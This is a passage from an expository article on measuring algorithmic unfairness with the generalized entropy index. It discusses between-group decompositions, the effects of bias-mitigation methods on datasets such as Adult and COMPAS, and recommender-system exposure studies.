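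Tightening the cap had no consistent effect on inequality between groups. The between-group component of the Theil index, computed for two groups in each dataset, rose on one of the datasets (Adult and COMPAS) and fell on the other. The gap in false negative rates widened on Adult and narrowed on COMPAS, and the gap in false positive rates changed similarly. The classifier treated the majority group more favourably on every dataset tested.

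Part of the explanation is that the between-group component was very small compared with the total, so a cap on the total hardly restricted it. The implementation may also matter, because Jin and colleagues trained one logistic regression and let the method choose among 201 cut-offs for its predicted probabilities. Tightening the cap could therefore change only how many people the classifier accepted, and Speicher and colleagues had already found that the between-group component goes up and down as that number changes.

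Jin and colleagues also prove that the between-group component is zero when all groups have the same share of deserving people and the same false positive and false negative rates, because the groups then have equal mean benefits. Groups in real data seldom have the same share of deserving people.

### Later tests

In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) applied seven methods for reducing group gaps, using neural networks on five datasets. They report each method's accuracy and acceptance rate, which are enough to approximate GE(2). The table gives these approximations for two datasets, using the share of deserving people in each (24% for Adult and 52% for COMPAS). The gap is the difference in acceptance rates, in percentage points, between men and women for Adult and between African-American and other defendants for COMPAS.

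| Method | Adult: gap | Adult: accepted | Adult: GE(2) | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accepted | COMPAS: GE(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 24.7% | 0.095 | 37.6 | 51.8% | 0.122 |
| Learning fair representations | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.153 | 86.6 | 49.0% | 0.189 |
| Disparate impact remover | 16.4 | 17.4% | 0.098 | 33.2 | 61.7% | 0.099 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 9.0 | 16.1% | 0.102 | 6.4 | 58.0% | 0.116 |
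| Meta fair classifier | 13.9 | 17.8% | 0.106 | 21.1 | 69.6% | 0.085 |
| Reject option classification | 5.5 | 39.3% | 0.093 | 3.1 | 52.8% | 0.132 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 4.6 | 15.1% | 0.134 | 7.0 | 54.5% | 0.151 |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 0.5 | 16.7% | 0.117 | 1.4 | 56.9% | 0.123 |

On Adult, all seven methods narrowed the gap, but six raised the total. The exception was reject option classification, which changes the least certain decisions and accepted 39% of people. The first method almost eliminated the gap by accepting almost nobody. On COMPAS, three methods narrowed the gap and lowered the total, and all three accepted clearly more people than the original classifier. So these methods affect the total partly by changing how many people the classifier accepts. A developer could control that side effect separately.

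These results show what happens to overall unfairness when developers use common tools with default settings. They aren't instances of the proposition, because equal acceptance rates don't produce equal mean benefits when the groups differ in the share of people who deserve acceptance.

The methods also change how people rank within each group. Goethals and colleagues compared the rankings from the original and adjusted classifiers, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. On the Adult dataset, learning fair representations gave a correlation of 0.00 among women and 0.03 among men, so the new rankings had almost no relation to the original ones. On law student data, the meta fair classifier nearly reversed the rankings, with correlations of −0.87 and −0.74.

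*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, methods for reducing bias substantially raised the share of the disadvantaged group that got the favourable outcome. In 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, they substantially lowered that share for the advantaged group. Both deserving and undeserving members of the advantaged group were accepted less often. Accepting fewer deserving members tends to raise inequality of benefits, while accepting fewer undeserving members tends to lower it, so total inequality can rise or fall.

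*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, January 2026) seems at first to show that groups and individuals can both gain. The method links each person to others and smooths the predictions along the links. The paper tests five kinds of links on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. The table gives the average changes compared with logistic regression, with the first two in percentage points.

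| Links between people | Gap in acceptance rates | Accuracy | Reported GE(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −13.2 | −1.7 | −0.178 |
| Everyone within a fixed distance | −5.8 | −1.4 | −0.151 |
| Through a shared node for each group | −11.0 | −2.7 | −0.278 |
| Nearest neighbours and group nodes | +0.9 | −1.6 | −0.171 |
| Fixed distance and group nodes | +6.4 | −0.1 | −0.009 |

The signs in the last column are probably reversed. The benefit in this study is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, so GE(2) is (1 − a)/(2a), where a is the accuracy, and it falls only when accuracy rises. But in every row, the reported change has the same sign as the change in accuracy and is about a tenth as large. The paper's general formula for the index also has 1 − α where it needs α − 1, which reverses the sign at α = 2. If the calculations contain the same error, overall unfairness rose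 with all five kinds of links, three of which also narrowed the group gap. The rise would be small. For instance, if accuracy fell from 75% to 72.3%, GE(2) would rise from 0.167 to 0.192.

Research on recommender systems suggests why closing the gap between groups so easily fails to lower total unfairness. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) includes tests of a language model that recommends jobs and music. Recommendation quality was almost as unequal within groups as among all users, however the researchers grouped them. If only 5% of total unfairness is between groups, eliminating that part raises the total if the within-group component grows by more than 5.3%. Li and colleagues warn that a method can equalize exposure across groups of sellers while concentrating it on a few sellers in each group. On three datasets, they found methods with similar total unfairness, but one method's was mostly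 between groups and another's was mostly within them.

### Why a higher total may be acceptable

Speicher and colleagues accept that the law, or the aim of redressing a particular prejudice, may justify focusing on gaps between groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe one such principle, the "less discriminatory alternative", which favors the algorithm with the least disparate impact on groups among equally effective ones. A developer who follows it looks for the classifier with the smallest group gap among those that are accurate enough, which is how the proposition defines G. The proposition therefore implies that following this principle can raise overall unfairness. That does not refute the principle, because its purpose is to stop an organization from disadvantaging a group when it has a workable alternative, and overall unfairness does not measure that.

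In the moral version of this reply, a gap between groups can be worse than an equal amount of inequality among individuals, for example because it continues a history of exclusion. Moving from C1 to C2 lowers the between-group component by 0.025 and raises the within-group component by 0.125, so it is an improvement only if between-group inequality has more than five times the weight of within-group inequality.

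This reply doesn't justify every rise in total unfairness. The bank that closed its gap by making 100 new mistakes could have closed it by correcting 100 old ones, so giving more weight to group equality is no reason to prefer the new mistakes. Levelling down is also hard to defend on these grounds. Goethals and colleagues cite work by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, who found that many methods for reducing bias can leave every group worse off.

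Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, denies that individual and group fairness conflict in principle. He argues that egalitarian accounts of fairness can support both, and that the apparent conflict comes mostly from applying the measures bluntly. The bank example fits this view because the gap consisted of wrongs to individuals, and correcting them served both aims. The view fits less well when no available classifier can correct such wrongs, which is the case the proposition covers.

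Binns's argument is stronger when the labels are unreliable. Suppose a bank's records wrongly mark 25 reliable women among 1,000 applicants as defaulters, and the bank rejects them and decides every other case correctly. GE(2) computed from these records is zero. If the bank then accepts the 25 women, their acceptances count as undeserved and GE(2) rises to 0.012. With correct labels, it would have fallen from 0.013 to zero. When an auditor has reason to think past discrimination has distorted the labels, a rise in the total after equalization is weak evidence of harm.

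Goethals and colleagues consider a simple case in which women earn 10% less than men with the same education because of bias, so a model trained on the data gives women scores 10% too low. The scores still rank people correctly within each group, so the best fair decisions use a separate cut-off for each, such as 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women. Goethals and colleagues prove that reordering people within a group makes sense only if the scores are also biased within that group. They note, however, that using the sensitive attribute in decisions may be unlawful in some settings.

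Separate cut-offs also conflict with Dwork's definition of individual fairness, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues show that other adjustments do too. If a model's predictions differ between groups, any adjustment that makes the finished predictions independent of group must itself use group membership, so some people with the same original prediction will get different results. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) gives sufficient conditions for the best predictions with equal outcomes across groups to still treat similar people similarly. The generalized entropy index can't detect these violations because it is anonymous.

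## What the between-group share does and does not show

Economists and auditors often summarize a decomposition by the between-group share of the total. For C1, the first classifier in the ten-person example, the share at α = 2 is 0.025/0.2 = 12.5%. Speicher and colleagues advise that, if the goal is to reduce overall unfairness, methods that only close gaps between groups help only when the between-group component is a large part of the total.

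The between-group share also depends on how the auditor defines the benefit, which α the auditor picks, and the number and sizes of the groups. Two audits can therefore produce different shares for algorithms that treat groups the same way.

### The coding of the benefit

Speicher and colleagues argue that the between-group component improves on a simple gap in error rates because it takes group sizes into account. In their example, 70% of the people who deserve refusal belong to group A and 30% to group B. One classifier wrongly accepts 80% of those in A and 60% of those in B, and a second wrongly accepts 60% in A and 80% in B, so the gap is 20 points for both. With a benefit of 1 for a correct refusal and 0 for a wrongful acceptance, the between-group component of GE(2) is 0.062 for the first classifier and 0.036 for the second. They conclude that the second is less unfair.

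For two groups with population shares p and 1 − p and a gap of d between their mean benefits, the between-group component is p(1 − p)d²/(2μ²), where μ is the overall mean benefit. The numerator is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084 for both classifiers, so their components differ only because μ is 0.26 for the first and 0.34 for the second. An applicant might well count acceptance as the benefit, even if it is undeserved. If the auditor gives 1 to a wrongful acceptance and 0 to a correct refusal, the means become 0.74 and 0.66, and the second classifier is now more unfair by this measure.

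| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group GE(2), correct refusal = 1 | 0.0621 | 0.0363 |
| Between-group GE(2), wrongful acceptance = 1 | 0.0077 | 0.0096 |
| Share at α = 2, either coding | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Share at α = 1, correct refusal = 1 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Share at α = 1, wrongful acceptance = 1 | 2.7% | 2.2% |

The share at α = 2 is the same under both codings because the component and the total have the same divisor, 2μ², which cancels. This leaves the variance of the smoothed distribution divided by the variance of the benefits. This ratio is R², the fraction of the variance that group membership accounts for. Adding a constant to every benefit, multiplying every benefit by a constant or reversing the scale doesn't change it. This is a good reason to report shares at α = 2, since the auditor's choice of zero affects them at α = 1 but not at α = 2.

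Benefit rules that rank or space the outcomes differently give different shares at every α. For the same C1 decisions, the share at α = 2 is 12.5% under the usual rule. It is zero if the benefit is acceptance, since C1 accepts half of each group. If the benefit is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, the groups have mean benefits of 1, 0.25 and 0.75, and the share is 37.5%. A share is therefore very hard to interpret unless the report also gives the benefit rule.

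### The number of groups

Dividing people into finer groups raises the between-group share even when the groups are arbitrary. Shorrocks and Wan (2004), in *Spatial Decomposition of Inequality*, argue that the expected between-group component grows with the number of groups because the groups get smaller, and the means of smaller groups vary more. They don't give a formal proof, but an exact formula for GE(2) can be derived in a few lines.

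Suppose an auditor assigns n people at random to K groups of any fixed sizes. Let V be the variance of the benefits, and let a person's deviation be their benefit minus the overall mean.

1. The deviations of all n people add up to zero. If one person has a deviation of x, the other n − 1 people therefore have an average deviation of −x/(n − 1). So the product of two different people's deviations is on average −V/(n − 1).
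2. In a group of m people, the square of the summed deviations contains m squares, each V on average, and m(m − 1) products of different people's deviations. Its average is mV − m(m − 1)V/(n − 1), which equals mV(n − m)/(n − 1).
3. Dividing by m² gives the average squared distance between the group's mean and the overall mean. Multiplying by the group's population share, m/n, gives the group's part of the between-group variance, V(n − m)/(n(n − 1)).
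4. The group sizes add up to n, so the terms n − m add up to Kn − n. The between-group variance is therefore V(K − 1)/(n − 1) on average.

Dividing by V gives the expected share at α = 2:

expected share = (K − 1)/(n − 1)

With 200 people in 20 groups, this is 19/199, or 9.5%. The formula does not depend on the sizes of the groups or on how benefits vary. With ten people in three groups, it gives 2/9, or 22%, which is more than C1's 12.5%. C1's share is therefore not evidence of a systematic difference between the groups.

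An auditor can correct for chance by subtracting the expected share c from the observed share and dividing by 1 − c. The corrected share is zero on average for meaningless groups and 100% when everyone in each group has the same benefit. Applied to R², this correction gives the adjusted R².

The correction hardly matters in a national survey with thousands of households and a handful of groups. Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, consider testing between-group inequality against random allocation and note that in practice such a test always rejects chance as the explanation. The correction matters more in an audit that crosses several attributes on a small test set. Morduch and Sicular (2002) warn that each added factor multiplies the number of groups, until the groups can be so small that their means and variances are highly unreliable.

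In real data, the choice of groups usually affects the between-group share more than their number does. Shorrocks and Wan collected studies that split national inequality by place. In studies using household data, splitting the population into two groups, urban and rural, gave an average share of 19.6%. Other splits by place, often with many more groups, averaged about 12%. A regression that controlled for the kind of split found that each additional group raised the share by only 0.07 percentage points on average. The number of groups has a clearer effect when one study merges or divides the same regions. In one set of Chinese consumption data, the share rose from 28% to 37% when the number of regions rose from 3 to 26.

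### What closing the gap would do

For GE(2), a between-group share of 12.5% means that unfairness would fall by 12.5% if a uniform shift within each group closed the gap between the groups. Closing the gap by proportional rescaling instead lowers C1's index to 0.155, a fall of 23%, which is almost twice the share.

In general, if rescaling gives every group the overall mean, the index falls by

between-group component + Σ p_g (r_g^α − 1) GE_g(α)

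where p_g is the group's population share, r_g its relative mean and GE_g its own index. The second term arises because rescaling changes each group's weight from p_g r_g^α to p_g. For C1 it adds 0.020 to the between-group component of 0.025, because the group with the highest mean is also the most unequal, and rescaling reduces its weight.

The second term can also be negative and larger in magnitude than the first. Suppose two people in one group have benefits of 0 and 1, and two people in another have 1 each. GE(2) is 0.167 and the between-group share is one third. Doubling both benefits in the first group, to 0 and 2, makes the group means equal. But GE(2) rises by 50% to 0.25, instead of falling by one third, because inequality within the first group now has more weight.

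The between-group share also depends on which source of inequality an analyst removes first. If the analyst first equalizes incomes within C1's groups, GE(2) falls by 0.175, and closing the gap between group means removes the remaining 0.025. If the analyst first closes the gap by rescaling, GE(2) falls by 0.045, and equalizing within the groups removes the remaining 0.155. Both orders are valid ways to account for the total of 0.2, but the between-group share is 12.5% in the first and 23% in the second.

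Foster and Shneyerov call a measure path independent if both orders give the same answer. In the generalized entropy family, this happens only at α = 0, where the second term in the formula is always zero. Shorrocks and Wan consider the decompositions at other values of α less satisfactory, partly for this reason.

An auditor has to choose between two properties, because no generalized entropy index has both. The between-group share equals the effect of proportional rescaling only for the mean log deviation, GE(0), and it is independent of the zero of the benefit scale only for α = 2.

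### A study of recommender systems

Li and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of how the choice of α and of groups affects conclusions about fairness. They compared the exposure of providers, which were 42 game publishers on Steam, 159 brands in Amazon's video games category, and 637 breweries on the review site BeerAdvocate. A product gains exposure from each place it takes in a user's list of 20 recommendations, and higher places count more. A provider's benefit is the average exposure of its products.

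They applied eight methods for making exposure fairer to two standard recommenders, LightGCN and SASRec. Four of them change how the recommender trains, and four reorder the finished lists. To make the methods comparable, they tuned each one to bring its validation accuracy as close as possible to 90% of the original recommender's. They averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds and calculated the index at α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

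In four of the six combinations of dataset and recommender, the same one of the four reordering methods was best at every α. In the other two, both on BeerAdvocate, the best method changed with α. With SASRec on BeerAdvocate, the two leading methods were FairRec and ElasticRank.

| α | FairRec | ElasticRank | Lower unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.893 | 1.222 | FairRec |
| 0.5 | 0.822 | 0.885 | FairRec |
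| 1 | 0.933 | 0.894 | ElasticRank |
| 2 | 1.952 | 1.561 | ElasticRank |

FairRec does more for breweries with little exposure, while ElasticRank does more to limit the exposure of the most prominent ones. With LightGCN on the same dataset, FairRec led at α = 0 and 0.5, ElasticRank at α = 1, and the PMMF method at α = 2.

Whether a method appears to reduce inequality can also depend on α. On the Amazon data with LightGCN, the training method FOCF lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.918 to 0.894 and roughly halved GE(2), from 13.1 to 6.6. But GE(0) rose from 9.5 to 13.2, because providers at the bottom did worse.

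Most of these reversals recur across runs. On Steam with SASRec, Li and colleagues examined 12 pairs of methods that ranked in opposite orders at α = 0 and α = 2. Seven pairs reversed in all five runs, and another four reversed in four runs. The remaining pair, whose scores at α = 2 were nearly equal, reversed in only one run.

To compute the shares, they divided the providers into three groups, either by the number of products offered or by how many interactions users had with each product in the training data. When providers were grouped by number of products, most of the unfairness was usually within groups, especially on Steam and BeerAdvocate. When providers were grouped by interactions, the between-group share was often much larger, above all on Steam. But for PMMF and ElasticRank with LightGCN on the Amazon data, the between-group share was larger when providers were grouped by number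 of products.

The random-group formula gives a baseline for these results. For three random groups, the expected between-group share at α = 2 is 2/41, or 4.9%, on Steam, but only 1.3% on the Amazon data and 0.3% on BeerAdvocate. The same small share could therefore be due to chance on Steam but probably not on BeerAdvocate.

Researchers must also choose how to define a provider. To avoid very small providers, Li and colleagues merged those with fewer than ten products into one artificial provider. On BeerAdvocate this combined 614 breweries, which together had more than a fifth of the beers. The total then excludes any inequality among these breweries, and the merged provider counts as only one of 637. Li and colleagues acknowledge that merging may affect the totals, the shares and even the ranking of the methods.

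### Zero benefits

At α = 0, a single benefit of zero makes the total infinite. If an analyst adds a tiny constant to avoid this, the between-group share also depends on that constant. Li and colleagues tested how much the constant changes GE(0) on Steam with SASRec, where the original recommender gave no exposure to 23 of the 42 publishers.

| Method | Publishers with no exposure | GE(0), constant 10⁻¹² of the mean | GE(0), 10⁻⁹ | GE(0), 10⁻⁶ |
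|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec alone | 23 | 15.44 | 11.65 | 7.87 |
| ElasticRank | 10 | 7.31 | 5.67 | 4.02 |
| PMMF | 2 | 1.96 | 1.63 | 1.30 |
| FOCF | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The size of these changes follows from the definition of GE(0), in which a publisher with no exposure adds about ln(1/η) to the sum, where η is the constant as a fraction of the mean. Making η a thousand times larger lowers that term by ln(1000) = 6.91. With 23 such publishers out of 42, GE(0) falls by 6.91 × 23/42 = 3.78, which is the drop between neighbouring columns in the first row. The values 15.44 and 7.87 therefore mostly reflect how many publishers got no exposure and which constant the researchers chose. The constant can also change the ranking, since FOCF is fairer than PMMF with the smallest constant and less fair with the other two.

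The constant affects the between-group share even more directly. If every group has some benefit, shrinking the constant hardly changes the group means, so the between-group component stays nearly the same while the total grows without limit. At α = 0, for example, C1's share falls from 1.0% to 0.5% when the constant is reduced from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² of the mean. An auditor could make the share as small as desired by choosing a smaller constant.

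The between-group share often rises with α, partly because some people have a benefit of zero. C1's share is 5.4% at α = 0.5, 9.1% at α = 1 and 12.5% at α = 2, because a small α gives great weight to the two people with a benefit of zero, and most of their disadvantage is within their groups. When Li and colleagues grouped publishers by interactions on Steam with SASRec, several methods' shares rose at low α and then fell at higher α. Zeros probably account for part of the initial rise, since most of the methods left some publishers without exposure.

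Li and colleagues recommend reporting the number of zeros and the constant alongside GE(0), and checking whether the ranking stays the same with a different constant. These precautions also seem necessary for a between-group share at α = 0, but not sufficient. If many benefits are zero, using a positive α avoids the problem entirely but loses path independence.

### Whether a small share means a small problem

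Between-group shares are usually small. Kanbur (2003), in *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions*, reports that studies of income or spending find shares below 15% for gender and race. Sudhir Anand found a share of about 15% for ethnic groups in Malaysia in the 1970s and concluded that the government should concentrate on inequality within ethnic groups. The same reasoning would support ignoring group gaps in algorithms when their share is small, as it was on the COMPAS data.

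The arithmetic partly explains why shares are small. Suppose the benefit is acceptance, the groups are the same size, and the algorithm accepts half of all applicants. The share at α = 2 is then the square of the gap in acceptance rates, so a gap of 50 points gives a share of 25% and a gap of 20 points gives 4%. Yet a 20-point gap means acceptance rates of 40% and 60%, which fail the four-fifths guideline for US hiring. Many people would call that a serious disparity, which a share of 4% would not suggest to most readers.

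Group size has an even stronger effect. If an algorithm refuses every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants and accepts half of everyone else, the between-group share is also 2%. The group contains too few people for the share to be much larger, however badly the algorithm treats them.

Kanbur gives several other reasons not to set priorities by the between-group share. Inequality measures count only individuals, but people's identities depend partly on the groups they belong to. This may be why the ratio of two racial groups' mean incomes matters more in politics than the between-group share. Differences due only to race or gender may also be unacceptable however little they contribute to total inequality. Finally, members of a group may share resources in ways that surveys miss, such as through temples, mosques or local services, in which case measured within-group inequality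 would be too high and the between-group share too low. This last reason is weaker for algorithms, since someone refused a loan gains little when a neighbour gets one.

The share also doesn't account for the cost of reducing each component. Kanbur recommends comparing specific policies by how much they reduce inequality per dollar spent. A bank might be able to close the gap between two groups by changing one cut-off, while reducing mistakes within the groups might require data it doesn't have. It could then sensibly start with the gap, even if the gap accounts for only 4% of the total. For the same reason, a larger share for education than for gender does not show that reducing inequality between education levels should come first.

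A small between-group share still shows that equalizing the group means, by giving everyone in a group the same extra benefit, would leave most of GE(2) in place. A developer who wants to reduce overall unfairness should know this. But concluding that between-group unfairness is a small problem because it is a small part of the total requires a separate argument.

### Comparing the share with its maximum

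Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2007), in *Reinterpreting between-group inequality*, propose dividing the between-group component by the largest value it could have with the same incomes and group sizes, instead of by total inequality. They argue that total inequality is an extreme standard for a division into two or five groups, because the between-group component would equal it if every household were its own group.

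To find that maximum, the analyst sorts all incomes from lowest to highest, then assigns the lowest incomes to the group with the lowest actual mean, the next lowest to the group with the next lowest mean, and so on. The between-group component of this rearranged population is the maximum. Shorrocks and Wan proved the result that this method relies on. If the incomes of two groups overlap and their means differ, swapping a high income in the poorer group for a lower one in the richer group raises the between-group component, so it was not yet at its maximum.

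From lowest to highest, C1's groups are 3, 1 and 2. Rearranging the benefits gives group 3 (0, 0, 1, 1), group 1 (1, 1) and group 2 (1, 1, 2, 2). The between-group component of GE(2) is then 0.1, so the rescaled share is 0.025/0.1 = 25%. If the groups could also change places in the order, the maximum would be 0.15 and the rescaled share 16.7%. Elbers and colleagues prefer to keep the actual order, which they call the "pecking order". They see little interest in comparing a country where one group has long been poorer than another with a world where the order is reversed.

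The rescaled share treats the earlier examples very differently. All three use acceptance as the benefit and α = 2.

| Acceptance rates | Group sizes | Usual share | Rescaled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | Equal | 4% | 4% |
| 10% and 30% | Equal | 6% | 25% |
| 0% and 50% | 2% and 98% | 2% | 100% |

In the last row, the small group already has the worst possible outcomes, so the share is at its maximum. In the first row, rescaling changes nothing, because an algorithm that accepts half of all applicants could accept everyone in one group and no one in the other. The share for a 20-point gap therefore stays small.

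Elbers and colleagues applied the method to survey data on household consumption, using the mean log deviation. Rescaling raised the between-group share from 8% to 15% for racial groups in the United States, and from 14% to 32% for groups defined by the language people speak at home in Panama. The effect of rescaling is clearest in the results for South Africa.

| Division of the South African population | Groups | Usual share | Rescaled share |
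|---|---|---|---|
| White and non-White | 2 | 27.1% | 79.6% |
| African and non-African | 2 | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| Four racial groups | 4 | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Race and language | 20 | 36.2% | 37.4% |

The usual share is about the same for the first two divisions, even though the spending of White and non-White people hardly overlapped (their means were 2,210 and 407 rand a month) and that of Africans and non-Africans overlapped considerably. The usual share also rises with every finer division. The rescaled share falls from 80% to 37%, which suggests that the division between White people and everyone else was the important one. *Revisiting Between-Group Inequality Measurement* (Lanjouw and Rao, 2011) uses a similar adaptation to study caste inequality in two Indian villages, partly because the usual share makes it hard to compare populations with different numbers of groups.

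The rescaled share and the within-group share don't add up to 100%, so they are not a decomposition, and Elbers and colleagues recommend using the rescaled share alongside the usual one. Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of chance, because dividing by a smaller number also raises the share for meaningless groups. The maximum depends on everyone's individual benefit, so a head office that has only each branch's size, mean and index can calculate the usual share but generally not the rescaled one.

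The rescaled share also stays the same when inequality inside the groups changes without making their incomes overlap. Elbers and colleagues illustrate this in the 2005 version of the paper with a country of serfs and landlords. At first all serfs have one income and all landlords have a higher one. Then luck makes incomes vary within each class, but the richest serf is still poorer than the poorest landlord. The usual share falls from 100%, but the rescaled share stays at 100%. Elbers and colleagues consider this correct, because being born a serf is as much of a barrier as before.

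But two bank branches would also have a rescaled share of 100% if customers' benefits ranged from 0.98 to 0.99 at one and from 1.01 to 1.02 at the other, although the difference between them is trivial. Neither version of the share measures how large a gap is, so an auditor should also report the group means.

### Why the share is not a cause

Li and colleagues caution that splitting inequality into between-group and within-group shares is a statistical partition and does not identify what produced the distribution. This applies even though people often say that a characteristic "explains" some percentage of inequality. An algorithm can produce a positive between-group share for sex without using sex. If it decides by income and women earn less than men, it will accept men and women at different rates.

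The share can also be zero when sex affects the decisions. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men score above a bank's cut-off, and the bank raises the cut-off for women until only 50% of them pass. The acceptance rates are now equal, so the between-group share is zero, yet one woman in ten is refused a loan because of her sex. An auditor can't detect this from the list of benefits and groups alone, and has to compare the decision about each woman with the decision the algorithm would make if her record listed her as a man.

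Most characteristics that define groups are also associated with other characteristics. Shorrocks and Wan note that location is associated with natural resources, weather, culture and institutions. The usual method attributes all of these influences to location. They think much of the large share of inequality between urban and rural areas in developing countries would disappear if analysts controlled for differences in prices, schooling and health care. In the example of the bank with two branches, the share for sex combined the effects of sex and branch.

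Causation can also run from the outcome to the group. Morduch and Sicular object that decomposition by group can't account for the possibility that income partly determines the variables used to explain it. For example, people may move to a city because they can afford to. Grouping providers by past interactions has the same weakness, because users can interact only with products they come across, and a recommender is one of the ways they do so. We would expect the large share on Steam if past exposure led to more interactions, which in turn led the recommender to give the same publishers more exposure. We would also expect it if users preferred those publishers' games, and the decomposition can't distinguish between these two explanations.
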